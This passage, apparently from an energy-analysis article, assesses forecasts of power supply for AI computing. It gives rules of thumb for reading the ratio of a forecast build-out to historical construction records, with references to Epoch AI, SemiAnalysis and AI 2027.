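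So far, the evidence supports Epoch AI on cost and the more cautious analysts on timing. Buyers have ordered 75 GW of equipment despite the price of on-site plants, but those orders appear to have added little generating capacity yet. If on-site plants power much more than 6 GW of computing equipment by the end of 2027, twice the level expected for the end of 2026, SemiAnalysis's view will look considerably stronger.

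### How to read a record ratio

The ratios are too rough for small differences to matter. The high and low estimates of the American record differ by a factor of nearly two, as do the estimates of power per chip, so a forecast with a ratio of 1.2 is no less credible than one with a ratio of 0.9. The limits below are rules of thumb based on a handful of cases.

A ratio below 1 means the size of the build-out is not a reason to reject the forecast. Whether the build-out will happen on time depends on where the record was set, whether the new plants can supply power at all hours, and how much power other customers need. For a date less than about four years away, projects already under construction are better evidence than any record.

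If the ratio is between 1 and 3, the forecast needs a specific explanation of what will be different. Spare capacity could reduce how much must be built, or a mass-produced technology could replace one that takes years to build. Forecasts in this range can come true, since China's additions tripled in four years, but that growth took a technology that was already expanding fast. Without such an explanation, a later date or a smaller total is more likely. A forecast with a ratio between 3 and 10 needs the same kind of explanation with much stronger evidence, because none of the build-outs compared here grew that much in a few years.

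When the ratio is above 10, today's construction industry could not meet the forecast even with several good years in a row. The forecast then depends on a new way of building, such as the self-replicating factories in AI 2027. Build records can't rule out such factories, because none has ever existed. But given those records, anyone who doubts they will be built has no reason to believe the electricity figures.
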